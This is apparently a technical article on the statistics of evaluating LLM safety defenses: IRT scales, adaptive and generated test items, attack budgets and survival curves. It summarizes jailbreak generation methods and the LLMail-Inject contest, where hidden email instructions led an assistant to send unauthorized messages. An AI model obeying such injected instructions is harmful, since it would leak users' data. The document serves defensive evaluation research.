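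Spagliardi and colleagues used a prior with a standard deviation of 1, which puts about 12% of models above a robustness of 1.19. On Anthropic Red Team, at least 67 of the 77 models, or 87%, were at or above that level. The prior therefore has the most effect on the models the method is supposed to separate. The top system's estimated robustness was 6.06, and the formula for the estimate implies that the fitted model predicts more failures at that level than the system had. If the relevant items have discriminations of about 1.5, it predicts about four more. A wider prior would have given the system a higher estimate. The order of the top models may be sound, but the distances between them depend partly on settings such as the prior.

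Neither of the two safety studies reports standard errors for its top models, although Spagliardi and colleagues give the formula for them. Bulut reports them for coding agents, with a median of 0.14 logits. Each agent attempted 500 tasks and the average success rate was 53%, so most of that test was far from both the floor and the ceiling. A safety study that claims to separate models scoring above 95% should report each model's standard error, along with the results under a second prior.

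#### Items that nobody fails

Attack 1 adds nothing to the comparison of W, X, Y and Z, because all four resisted it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items before fitting, along with items that had no valid answers, leaving 5,067 of 5,255 items. A tester who deletes such items to rank systems should put them back before estimating a failure rate, because they help set an upper bound on it.

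### One scale or several?

Placing defenses and test items on one scale assumes that a single number can describe a defense's robustness. If a defense is good at stopping direct requests but bad at stopping hidden instructions, its position on the scale will depend on how many items of each kind the test contains.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this with 192 chat models and eight benchmarks. They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave every model up to eight estimates. For the 134 models with complete data, they then looked for a smaller number of underlying factors that could explain how the estimates varied together. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They chose three:

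| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks judge replies |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Smaller trained scoring models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of fixed phrases |

Estimates from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench were strongly correlated (0.89). OR-Bench-Hard, which tests over-refusal, loads on the same factor with the opposite sign.

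Surprisingly, AdvBench and HarmBench belong to different factors although both consist of harmful requests, and Do-Not-Answer, another set of requests that a model should refuse, is grouped with a test of truthfulness. The three factors match the three types of judge in the last column of the table, and the previous section showed how much the choice of judge can alter a score. Some of the separation may therefore come from the scoring rather than from the models. Scoring the AdvBench replies again with HarmBench's judge would help settle this. The researchers regard only the existence of at least two factors as firmly established.

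Other studies find different numbers of dimensions. Ai2 analyzed 100 models on 16 benchmarks, six of them tests of reasoning, and found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning. BBQ, a test of social bias that researchers commonly group with safety benchmarks, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning but had almost no correlation with safety. ToxiGen, on which models averaged 92%, was only weakly related to either dimension. A ceiling alone can cause this, because scores that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything. In contrast, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that one dimension dominated on a set of harmful prompts in ten languages.

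The number of dimensions depends on the mix of tests, so a tester has to check it for each new collection. Items of one kind, scored by one judge, often fit on a single scale. For a broader collection, separate estimates for each kind of attack are safer than one overall number.

A good overall result can also hide the problem at the top. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that a 40-item test distinguished 99.5% of model pairs on at least one of eight benchmarks. But the 134 models ranged from very small open models to large commercial ones, so most pairs were easy to tell apart, and each pair had eight chances to differ. Of the 41 pairs the test couldn't separate, 24 paired versions of a model from the same company. Those pairs are more like the comparisons a developer makes when testing a small change to a defense.

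### Comparing defenses instead of models

These studies rank models, but a buyer or developer often wants to compare defenses for the same model. The simplest approach is to treat each combination of a model and a defense as a separate test-taker. Ten models, each tested with no defense and with five different ones, give 60 test-takers. The effect of a defense on a model is then the model's robustness with the defense minus its robustness without it, and this effect can differ between models. But the 60 test-takers provide less information than 60 unrelated systems would, because the same model tends to fail the same items whichever defense it has.

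The alternative is to give the defense its own term. Researchers have done this for *scaffolds*, the programs that give a coding agent its tools and instructions. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, add the ability of the model to the ability of the scaffold and subtract the difficulty of the task. Bulut adds a further term for each particular pair of model and scaffold. With a defense in place of the scaffold, the formula becomes

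logit(P) = m + d + s − b,

where m is the robustness of the model alone, d is what the defense adds on average, s is the extra effect of this particular pair, and b is the difficulty of the attack. Suppose a model with a robustness of 0.5 faces an attack with a difficulty of 1. Without a defense it resists 38% of the time. A defense worth 1.2 raises that to 67%, if the pair has no special effect.

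The pair term allows for defenses that suit some models better than others. It also captures effects that are not additive on the logit scale, such as that of the filter described earlier, which catches three quarters of harmful answers from any model. A tester can fit the formula with and without the term and check whether dropping it makes the fit significantly worse. Dropping it did so on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, where the pair effects had a standard deviation of 0.54 logits, compared with 1.29 for the model effects.

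In Bulut's SWE-bench results, 93 of the 111 models appeared with only one scaffold, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of each of those models from that of its scaffold. Scaffolds seemed to account for 38% of the variation in ability in the full data. The figure was 14%, with a wide margin of error, among the 35 runs where every model had at least two scaffolds and every scaffold had at least two models. Published tests of defenses have the same weakness whenever each company tests its own defense on its own model. To separate the effect of the defense from that of the model, testers need to run several defenses on the same models and include each model with no defense.

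Extreme scores caused by errors distort these models especially badly. Two of the SWE-bench runs had faulty result files. One file marked every task as failed, although the run's reported score was 69.6%. Including the two runs would have raised the estimated variance of the pair effects from 0.29 to 1.67. In a safety test, a broken filter that blocks every reply or an attack script that crashes could distort the comparison in the same way.

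The formula can also predict how a defense will perform on a model it hasn't been tested with, but the prediction becomes less accurate as the pair effects grow. In Bulut's simulations, pair effects with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits led to errors of about 5 percentage points in the predicted success rate, and a standard deviation of 1 logit led to errors of 14 to 15 points. On the real SWE-bench data, the formula's predictions for new pairs of known models and scaffolds were off by 7.4 points on average, compared with 7.2 points when using the average of the model's other runs. A developer should still test the combination it plans to release.

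### Attacks that suit one defense: an example from languages

The assumption that an attack has the same difficulty for every defense is doubtful when attackers adapt. An attack built to exploit one filter may be very effective against it and useless against another. Zhang and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in their study of safety training across languages, where a prompt could be unusually effective in one language.

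They sent 315 harmful prompts, each in ten languages, to 16 models from five companies. Most models ran with four different settings for the randomness of their replies, which made 61 test-takers in all. Each test-taker answered every prompt ten times in each language, for a total of about 1.9 million replies, and GPT-5.2 judged whether they were safe. The researchers then fitted

logit(P) = a[(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)],

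where P is the probability of a safe reply. As before, θ is the model's robustness, and a and b are the prompt's discrimination and difficulty. The other three terms describe differences from English:

- γ (gamma) is how much harder the language is for models in general.
- δ (delta) is how much more or less robust this model is in this language.
- τ (tau) is how much harder this prompt is in this language than the other terms predict.

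To compare defenses, a tester could replace the languages with defenses and English with a model that has no defense. A low γ would indicate that a defense makes most attacks easier to resist, δ would show which models the defense suits, and a high τ would indicate that an attack is unusually good at getting past the defense.

The τ values were useful for finding faulty items. A prompt about hot-wiring a car had the highest values. Its Bengali version asked how to warm up a car, and the judge rated models' replies as safe only 43% of the time. From the failure rate alone, these answers would have looked like evidence of weak safety training in Bengali. Native speakers found six severe mistranslations among the prompts with the most extreme values, though translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ overall.

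The three language terms can easily account for the same differences. If every prompt is harder in Swahili, the model could assign the difference to γ or to 315 separate values of τ. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 *anchor* prompts that seemed to behave most similarly across languages, and used a prior to keep their τ values close to zero. They considered only prompts with safe-reply rates between 5% and 95%, because prompts at the extremes provide too little information about differences between languages. A test with almost every item at the ceiling may have too few usable anchors.

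The ranking of the 61 test-takers by estimated θ had a correlation of 0.81 with their ranking by overall failure rate, and 43% of them moved by at least ten places. Much of this movement probably occurred because θ describes robustness in English while the overall failure rate combines ten languages, so it is not strong evidence that IRT uncovered large hidden differences. Within each language, the agreement between the two rankings was above 0.90.

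The method for choosing anchors is the part most likely to fail with defenses. Zhang and colleagues tested it on simulated data in which they knew which prompts behaved differently across languages. When the differences went equally in both directions, at most about 4% of the chosen anchors were prompts of this kind. When these prompts were all harder outside English and made up half the set, they were 60% of the chosen anchors, which is worse than choosing at random. Attacks tailored to a new defense would create the same one-sided pattern, because all of them would be harder for that defense to resist. A tester should therefore choose anchor attacks by origin, using ones that nobody developed against any of the defenses being compared, and estimate the effect of tailored attacks separately.

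## Matching the difficulty of the test to the defense

As the previous section showed, items matched to a system's robustness measure it far more precisely than items that are much too easy. A tester can get matched items by assembling a harder set, choosing from a large bank as the test goes along, or generating new ones for each system.

### Harder fixed sets

The simplest remedy for a saturated test set is to replace it with a harder one, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from tests of knowledge. Claude Opus and Qwen Plus scored 91.3% and 90.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but were more than 20% apart on the harder SuperGPQA. SuperGPQA also covers 285 disciplines, so some of the gap may come from the change in subject matter.

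Testers often build a harder test set from prompts that an existing model failed, which biases the set against that model. Suppose two equally robust models, C and D, each fail 50 of 1,000 prompts, and 20 of those prompts defeat both. If the tester uses C's 50 failures as the new set and both models respond as before, the attack success rate (ASR) is 100% for C and 40% for D. In practice, C would resist some of these prompts on a second try, which would narrow the gap but close it only if C's failures were pure chance.

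Pooling the failures of both models gives a set of 80 prompts, and each model fails 50 of them. This set is fair to C and D, but a third model of the same robustness would probably look stronger than either, because its failures weren't used to build the set.

A safer method is to choose a strength of attack instead of individual prompts. The tester runs a pilot with perhaps 30 prompts at each of several strengths and finds the strength at which the defenses resist about half the attacks on average. The tester then discards the pilot prompts and draws a few hundred new ones of the same kind at that strength, so that no prompt is chosen for the final test because a particular defense failed on it. The kind of attack can still favor one defense, so it helps to mix several kinds.

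### Linking old scores to new ones

Results on a harder set also can't be compared directly with earlier results. If last year's model resisted 96% of the old set and this year's model resists 70% of the new one, the percentages alone don't show which model is more robust. To compare them, the tester needs to include some of the same items (*anchor items*) in both sets or run some of the same systems on both.

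Suppose a tester includes 30 old items in the new test as anchors and fits the Rasch model to each test separately, setting zero at the average robustness of the systems that took it. The anchors have an average difficulty of 0 on the old scale and −1.5 on the new one, because they are easier for the newer systems. Adding 1.5 to every estimate from the new test puts it on the old scale. A new model at 0.4 moves to 1.9, which the tester can compare directly with last year's model at 1.2.

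In the two-parameter model, the unit of the scale can differ as well as the zero point, so the conversion needs a multiplier:

old value = A × new value + B.

A is the standard deviation of the anchors' difficulties on the old scale divided by their standard deviation on the new one. B is their mean on the old scale minus A times their mean on the new one. Psychologists call this the mean-sigma method.

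Tests can also be linked through shared test-takers. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, divided large benchmarks into blocks of at least 100 items, fitted each block separately and linked the blocks through the models, which had all answered every item. A developer can likewise link an old safety test to a new one by running a few older models on both.

Anchor items have to distinguish between the systems that take them. Testing five new systems on 30 anchors gives 150 results for estimating the shift between the scales. If the systems resist half the anchors, the standard error of the shift is about 0.16 logits, treating everything else as known. If they resist 99%, it is about 0.8. Once the old test is saturated, a developer therefore can't reliably link it to the new one through new models alone, and needs older, weaker models that still fail some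 of the old items.

The anchors must also stay as hard as they were. If a developer has trained its new models on the old items, those models will resist the anchors unusually well, and the link will make the new items look harder and the new models more robust than they are. A tester can drop any anchor that has become much easier relative to the others, but this doesn't work if all the anchors have leaked, which is a reason to keep them private.

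### Choosing items during the test

In adaptive testing, a program picks each item according to the results so far. It needs a bank of items whose difficulty and discrimination are already known, and then works as follows:

1. Start with a rough estimate of the system's robustness, usually the middle of the scale.
2. Choose the unused item that gives the most Fisher information at that estimate.
3. Run the item and record whether the system resists.
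4. Estimate the robustness again from all the results so far.
5. Stop if the standard error is small enough or the budget has run out. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The table shows a short run. The bank has several items at every half unit of difficulty. All items have a discrimination of 1.5, so the most informative item is always the one whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate. The prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

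| Item | Difficulty | Result | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | resisted | 1.04 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 1.0 | resisted | 1.79 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 2.0 | failed | 1.34 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1.5 | resisted | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 2.0 | failed | 1.51 | 0.64 |

The early estimates fluctuate because each is based on one or two results. About 15 more items of similar difficulty would reduce the standard error to 0.3. A fixed test with difficulties spread evenly from −3 to 3 would need about 48 items to reach the same precision.

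The program Li and colleagues use picks each item at random from the five most informative, so that it doesn't keep returning to one type. It gives every model between 30 and 500 items, and within those limits it stops when the standard error falls below a chosen value, so models whose tests stop before the maximum are measured with about the same precision. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense with 5,600 items, 41 items were enough to give estimates within an average of 0.157 units of those from the full set.

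### Results on safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate a model's full score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, at 1 to 3% of the usual cost. The errors were 18 to 34% smaller than with ten random items, and the resulting rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks.

The advantage of adaptive over random selection shrank as the tests got longer. With 25 items, adaptive selection's errors were 4 to 21% smaller, but with 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The advantage lasted longer on a combined score for all eight, where random selection needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptively chosen ones.

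Spagliardi and colleagues measured how well a short test reproduced the ranking of ten models that they had left out when fitting the items. The table shows how many adaptive items they needed for a rank correlation of 0.90, and the correlation they got with the same number of random items.

| Benchmark | Items in full test | Adaptive items needed | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
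| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | not reached with 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Using six items instead of 5,694 makes the test much shorter, but with about 50 items, random selection did nearly as well as adaptive selection on AIR-Bench too. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that only a few AIR-Bench items discriminate sharply. The adaptive program uses those first and then has only less discriminating items left, while a larger random sample includes some of the sharp ones by chance.

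On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection had reached only 0.82 with 3,000. The researchers had results from just 29 models and left out ten, so they fitted more than 11,000 items to the answers of 19. Adaptive selection favors the items that look most discriminating, and many of those may have looked that way by chance.

The savings from adaptive testing matter more when each reply is expensive to collect. Collecting 29 models' multiple-choice answers to SafetyBench and WMDP cost about $100 in total. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend adaptive testing for benchmarks that people will use repeatedly and that are expensive to judge, and the full benchmark for a single evaluation. In tests of defenses, adaptive testing is best suited to attacks that take hours of computation or human effort per item.

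### Fewer items, same ceiling

These studies judged an adaptive test by how closely it matched the full benchmark. If the full benchmark can't separate the best defenses, a ten-item test that matches it perfectly can't either. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues similarly warn that a shorter test does not extend the scope of the benchmark behind it.

The six-item result also comes from a benchmark without a ceiling effect, AIR-Bench, where none of the 82 models scored above 95%. On Anthropic Red Team, where 67 of 77 models scored above that, the adaptive test needed 51 items. Even there, a correlation of 0.91 across ten models drawn from the whole range is weak evidence that the test ranks the top few correctly.

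An adaptive program can measure a strong defense better when the bank contains hard items among thousands of easy ones, because it goes straight to the hard ones. But it can't use items harder than those in the bank. If even the hardest items are far too easy for the defense, the estimate rises with each success, the standard error barely falls, and a program that stops at a fixed precision runs until it uses up its budget.

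Li and colleagues claim that their method recovers differences that average scores don't show. When they ranked more than 3,000 models by estimated ability instead of accuracy, between 23 and 31% of the models moved by more than ten places. Ten places is only about 0.3% of a list that long, so many of these moves may be trivial.

When adaptive testing is used to compare two defenses, each defense gets different items, so the tester loses the paired comparison described earlier, and the result depends on accurate estimates of item difficulty. For just two defenses, testing both on the same fixed set of suitably difficult items is usually simpler and easier to check.

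### Generating items: a forerunner

When a bank of test items runs out of hard ones, the tester has to make more. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2024) did this with a language model in a system called GETA, which they described in *Raising the Bar*. They argued that ordinary adaptive testing assumes a bank that covers every difficulty, and that no fixed bank will do so for long. They had noticed that successive GPT models looked less and less toxic on an old set of prompts, while newer sets drew much more harmful text from the same kind of model.

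A generator was trained on 15,000 items about social bias, ethics and toxicity to write items of a requested difficulty. At each step, the program estimated a model's level and asked for 100 new items at that level. Eight models answered them, and the program used the answers to calculate how hard the items were. It then updated that model's score using the items closest to the requested difficulty, and retrained the generator on items that missed it by a wide margin.

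Jiang and colleagues also replaced their generator with two existing programs that write attacks, and all eight models scored almost zero. Attack generators favor attacks that make models fail, so using one tends to replace a ceiling effect in robustness scores with a floor effect.

The new items changed some rankings greatly. The small Llama 2 chat model ranked seventh of eight on toxicity in an ordinary fixed test and first under GETA. To judge which method was better, the researchers compared the scores with public leaderboards and with items from other sources. On social bias, GETA agreed closely with the leaderboards (0.95) but poorly with items from unfamiliar sources (0.39). With only eight models, these figures are not enough to show which ranking is right.

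### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

Wang and colleagues developed a more direct method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which looks for items that a system resists about half the time. They applied it to four kinds of behavior: refusing harmful requests, avoiding over-refusal, following detailed instructions and not giving in to users who insist on a false claim. Each has its own scale, and the description here covers the one for harmful requests.

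The process began with a reference panel of nine open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek families, ranging from 4 to 72 billion parameters. A language model then wrote 500 candidate items by combining requests from public test sets with up to three jailbreak techniques from a published list of 397.

The researchers planned to collect 40 replies from each panel model to each item, or 180,000 in total, with a quick check to drop clearly unsuitable items early. Repeating an item shows whether a model succeeds on it only some of the time. A single reply can only be a success or a failure, but 40 replies estimate a true success rate of 50% with a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

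An item was kept if at least one panel model resisted it between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 293 of the 500 items. The Rasch model was then fitted to the results, and the item difficulties were held fixed. On this scale, the nine models ranged from −0.76 to 1.05.

A new model first takes an adaptive test from this bank, usually stopping within about 50 items. If its estimate falls more than half a unit outside the panel's range, the program searches for new items. It gives each attempt a reward of

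1 − 2|p − 0.5|,

where p is the share of replies in which the model resists. The reward is 1 at 50% and 0 at either extreme. When an item is too easy, the program tends to combine more techniques, and when it is too hard, fewer. It also returns more often to requests and techniques that have worked before. It aims for 50 items and needs only the ability to send the model prompts.

To place the new items on the old scale, the researchers have the nine panel models answer each item 40 times, then estimate the items' difficulties while holding the panel's robustness fixed. This is linking through shared test-takers, and it requires up to 18,000 replies each time a new model falls outside the range.

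To check the search, Wang and colleagues ran it on each of the nine panel models. More robust models generally got harder items, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on harmful requests, or 0.82 when they excluded each model's results on its own items.

The same check shows the selection bias described above. The program chose items that a model resisted about half the time, but for eight of the nine models, the fitted scale predicted a resistance rate above 50%. For a small DeepSeek model, it predicted 83%, so those items were much harder for that model than its overall robustness would suggest. The average prediction was slightly below 50% for following instructions and for holding to the truth, so the bias was not universal.

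### Falcon-H1R-7B on harmful requests

Wang and colleagues tested the method on five models from outside the panel's families. Three were above the panel's range on harmful requests. The table shows four estimates for each, from the adaptive test and from the full bank of 293 items, both with and without the newly generated items.

| Model | Adaptive test | Full bank | Adaptive test plus new items | Full bank plus new items |
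|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 4.91 | 3.60 | 3.12 | 3.28 |
| phi-4 | 2.76 | 2.19 | 2.80 | 2.26 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 2.11 | 1.78 | 2.01 | 1.79 |

The adaptive test put Falcon's robustness at 4.91, far above the strongest panel model's 1.05, while the full bank put it at 3.60. The difference between the two estimates is large in practice. On an item that the strongest panel model resists half the time, 4.91 implies a failure rate of about 2%, and 3.60 implies about 7%.

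The rule for keeping items helps explain why the bank measured Falcon poorly. An item that the strongest panel model resists only 20% of the time has a difficulty of about 2.4 on the Rasch scale. Few items much harder than that can meet the rule, so the adaptive program soon ran short of items near Falcon's level.

The search then produced 50 new items, and the researchers kept the 47 that the panel could calibrate. Adding them to the full bank gave Falcon an estimate of 3.28, and adding them to the adaptive items gave 3.12. The gap between the short and long tests fell from 1.31 to 0.16, and the implied failure rate in the example became 10 to 11%.

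The new items helped less with phi-4, whose two estimates were 0.57 apart before and 0.54 apart afterwards. The reported standard errors were 0.03 and 0.05, so they clearly leave out an important source of error. They are accurate only if the item difficulties are exactly right and the model behaves on every item as the Rasch formula predicts. In the panel, the observed and predicted rates for generated items typically differed by about 19 percentage points, more than twice what chance would produce with 40 replies. If Falcon's rates differed from the predictions by as much, the error from 47 items would be about 0.11, roughly double the reported 0.05.

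The three models ranked in the same order in all four columns. The new items mainly changed the gaps between them. Falcon's lead over phi-4 is 1.02 with the full bank and 0.32 with the adaptive items. The full bank was enough for a buyer who needs only the order, but the last two columns give very different estimates of how much safer Falcon is.

Selection may also explain part of Falcon's drop from 3.60 to 3.28, because the search chose items according to Falcon's own replies. The full-bank estimate for phi-4 rose slightly after the same procedure, so selection can't be the full explanation.

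### Dependence on the panel and the judge

Extending the scale moved the floor effect from Falcon's test to the panel's. On an item with a difficulty of 3.2, close to Falcon's level, an average panel model should resist only about 4% of the time, or once or twice in 40 replies. Each new item's estimated difficulty therefore depends on rare cases of resistance by models about three units weaker than Falcon, and assumes that the logistic curve keeps its shape over that distance.

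Wang and colleagues checked how much the scale depended on any one panel model by removing each in turn. On harmful requests, the order of the items hardly changed, and the removed model's own estimate moved by at most 0.034. The typical item moved by 0.115, about three times what chance would explain, and across the four categories a few items moved by more than 10 units. The researchers acknowledge that removing one model is a milder test than replacing the panel.

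The Rasch model predicted held-out results better than the more complicated models tested in three of the four categories. On harmful requests, a model that allows even the weakest systems to resist some of the time did better, which makes it riskier to use the Rasch curve far beyond the panel.

A current commercial model may be further above this panel than Falcon was. A tester could bridge the gap by adding intermediate systems to the panel, so that each new batch of items has some panel members near its level. Every step adds linking error, so a few well-spaced systems are better than a long chain.

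A language model judged the replies to harmful requests. Its false alarms can hide most of the difference between two defenses that both score near 0%, but they matter much less for items near the boundary.

Judge errors are harder to correct when they differ between systems. Wang and colleagues expect systematic judge bias to shift all scores in a category by the same amount, which would preserve comparisons within that category. This holds only if the bias is the same for every system, and Chouldechova and colleagues pointed out that it may not be.

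The judge's rule also counts a reply as safe if it contains no useful harmful content, even if it is off-topic, so some of Falcon's high score could come from misunderstanding complicated prompts. Over-refusal could also explain some of it, since Falcon scored −2.20 on that scale, the worst of the five new models and well below the panel's lowest score of −1.27. The harmless tasks recommended earlier would help rule out both explanations.

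### Average difficulty and the worst case

A defense's position on the scale summarizes its results on many items, but an attacker needs only the attack that works best. Suppose defense X resists 99% of attempts with each of ten attacks, while defense Y resists every attempt with nine of them and 90% with the tenth. Both resist 99% on average. An attacker who knows Y's weak point and makes 15 independent attempts has a 79% chance of getting through, compared with 14% against X.

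In Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, an attack that works every time has a resistance rate of 0%, so the search gives it no reward and leaves it out of the set of boundary items. This is sensible when the aim is to measure a typical level of robustness, since such an attack gives little information about where the boundary is. But the attack may be the most important result in the run for a developer about to release the model.

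The searches also cover only the requests and techniques in their lists. The published method uses a fixed prompt for harmful requests, so it doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who changes tactics during a conversation. A developer can use boundary items to compare versions of a defense during training. But the developer should also save and retest every item that the search rejects as too hard, and run a separate attack aimed only at breaking the defense.

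## Measuring the effort needed to break a defense

An attacker who can keep trying will get past most current defenses. If a test allows enough attempts, every defense in a comparison may have an attack success rate (ASR) near 100%, and the test can no longer distinguish them. The defenses may still differ greatly in how many attempts, hours or dollars the attacker needed. Effort has no upper limit, so measuring it can distinguish defenses that all eventually fail.

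### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt on an item succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

The table applies this to two defenses, one that fails 3% of the time per attempt and one that fails 10% of the time.

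| Attempts | ASR at 3% per attempt | ASR at 10% per attempt | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% | 7 |
| 10 | 26% | 65% | 39 |
| 20 | 46% | 88% | 42 |
| 50 | 78% | 99.5% | 21 |
| 100 | 95% | nearly 100% | 5 |

A tester who allows 100 attempts would probably call both defenses broken, while one who allows 10 would see a large difference between them. The number of attempts allowed works much like item difficulty, because both ASRs stay near the floor if it is too small and reach the ceiling if it is too large. For these two defenses, the gap is widest at about 17 attempts.

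The median number of attempts needed is ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p), rounded up, which gives 23 for the stronger defense and 7 for the weaker one. The means are 1/p, or about 33 and 10, which are higher than the medians because a few unlucky attackers need many more attempts. At 3% per attempt, about one attacker in twenty still hasn't succeeded after 100 attempts.

### Why real attempts don't follow the formula

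In real tests, attacks succeed more easily on some items than on others. For example, a uniform defense might fail on 3% of attempts for every item, while a patchy one fails on 60% of attempts for 10 items out of 100 and never fails on the other 90. After one attempt, the patchy defense looks weaker, with an ASR of 6% against 3%. By the fourth attempt, the uniform defense has the higher ASR, and after 100 attempts its ASR is 95%, compared with 10% for the patchy defense. Putting the patchy defense's average of 6% into the formula would wrongly predict an ASR of 99.8% after 100 attempts.

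The formula gives wrong results because each failed attempt is evidence that the item is hard. Attempts also depend on each other. An attacker who learns from failures becomes more likely to succeed, while one who resends nearly the same prompt gains little. Outside a test, a company may close the attacker's account.

Testers should therefore publish the whole curve of ASR against attempt budget. A single point would have shown only one of the two rankings in the example above. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number and arrangement of attempts.

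If the attempts on an item have no particular order, the tester can estimate the early part of the curve from all of them. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of attacks that try many altered versions of a prompt, does this by calculating the probability that a random selection of the attempts contains no success. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts on an item succeeded. A random three of the ten contain no success with probability (8 × 7 × 6) / (10 × 9 × 8), or 47%, so the estimated ASR for this item with three attempts is 53%. When an attacker adapts from one attempt to the next, the tester has to keep the attempts in their real order.

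The study drew 10,000 altered versions of each prompt and plotted the share of prompts still unbroken. At first the share fell more and more slowly, as expected when prompts differ in difficulty. At large budgets the hardest prompt alone determined the curve, and this happened sooner in smaller sets. The far end of a curve from 50 or 100 prompts may therefore depend on one prompt, which is one reason to distrust extrapolation to untested budgets.

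### Submissions before success in an email contest

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that produced the largest public record of how hard people had to work to break a defense. Contestants wrote emails with hidden instructions for a simulated email assistant. They succeeded if the assistant sent an unauthorized message and the defense failed to flag the attack. They knew how the defenses worked, got feedback on every submission and faced no penalty for failures. In the first phase, 292 teams made 370,724 submissions, and fewer than 1% succeeded.

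That overall rate doesn't rank the defenses well, because teams often worked on one setup for a long time and then reused a successful email on others. The researchers therefore counted each team's submissions before its first success. For each setup, they also reported the share of participating teams that eventually solved it. The table compares three detectors. The text classifier looks only at the wording, TaskTracker checks whether the model's internal activity has drifted from the user's task, and the LLM judge is a language model prompted to flag injected instructions.

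| Detector | Mean submissions before first success | Teams that solved the data-theft level | Successful instructions caught when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 89 (± 426) | 60% | 60.4% |
| TaskTracker | 159 (± 519) | 44% | 76.1% |
| LLM judge | 506 (± 948) | 32% | 99.4% |

The third column covers the level where contestants had to make an assistant built on GPT-4o-mini send out a figure from another email. The last column covers emails, from all setups, that had made the assistant use its sending tool, whether or not a detector flagged them at the time.

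The detectors rank in the same order on all three measures, but the means could be misleading. The plus-or-minus figures are presumably standard deviations. If every submission had the same chance of success, the standard deviation would be about as large as the mean. For the text classifier, it is nearly five times as large. A few teams with very long searches probably account for much of that mean, and a typical successful team may have needed far fewer than 89 submissions. Medians would describe the typical team better.

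The means also leave out every team that never succeeded. More teams failed against the LLM judge than against the classifier, so leaving them out makes the classifier look stronger by comparison, and the real difference in effort is probably larger than the nearly sixfold difference in the table.

The difference was much larger in the replay, where the classifier missed 39.6% of the attacks and the LLM judge missed 0.6%, a ratio of 66 to 1. An attacker sending emails at random from this collection would need about 66 times as many to get past the judge as to get past the classifier. Contestants needed only about six times as many, partly because of the missing teams but probably also because they adapted to the detector they faced. The strict threshold set for the classifier in the replay may also have made it miss more. Detection rates on stored attacks are therefore a poor guide to how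 much effort an attacker who adapts will need to break a defense.

However, wording that hides an instruction from the detectors seems to make the assistant less likely to follow it. About 19% of the emails that the detectors flagged had made the assistant use the tool, compared with 4% of those they didn't flag.

Stacking all the defenses reduced the share of teams that solved the data-theft level to 17%. In a second phase with improved defenses, no submission got past the full stack on GPT-4o-mini. The organizers changed several defenses at once, so the result doesn't show which change helped. It also gives only a lower bound on the effort needed to break the stack.

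The emails that contestants wrote can still distinguish between newer models, since a tester who replays them reuses months of human work. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded at most 0.2% of the time on earlier benchmarks for agents, but 22.8% of the time with these emails. The emails succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5 mini and 58% against GPT-4o.

### Attackers who give up

In statistics, an attacker who stops without succeeding is called *censored*. We know only that this attacker would have needed more attempts than they made. Dropping censored attackers from the analysis makes a defense look weaker than it is, while assuming they could never have succeeded makes it look stronger.

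Suppose six attackers try each of two defenses, G and H. Against G, five succeed, after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 attempts, and one gives up after 60. Against H, three succeed, after 10, 30 and 50 attempts, while one gives up after 20 and two give up after 60. Successful attackers needed an average of 30 attempts against either defense, although three attackers failed against H and only one failed against G.

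The Kaplan–Meier method uses data from all six attackers to build a survival curve, which shows the share who have not yet succeeded. At each success, the method multiplies that share by the fraction of attackers still trying who remain unsuccessful. The table shows the calculation for defense H.

| Attempt | Attackers still trying | Event | Estimated chance that H still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
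| 10 | 6 | one succeeds | 5/6 = 83% |
| 20 | 5 | one gives up | 83% |
| 30 | 4 | one succeeds | 83% × 3/4 = 63% |
| 50 | 3 | one succeeds | 63% × 2/3 = 42% |
| 60 | 2 | both give up | 42% |

The calculation includes the attacker who left after 20 attempts only up to that point. By attempt 50, the estimated chance of a break is 58% for H and 83% for G. The median number of attempts needed for a break is 50 for H and 30 for G. With only six attackers per defense, the 25-point gap is less than one standard error.

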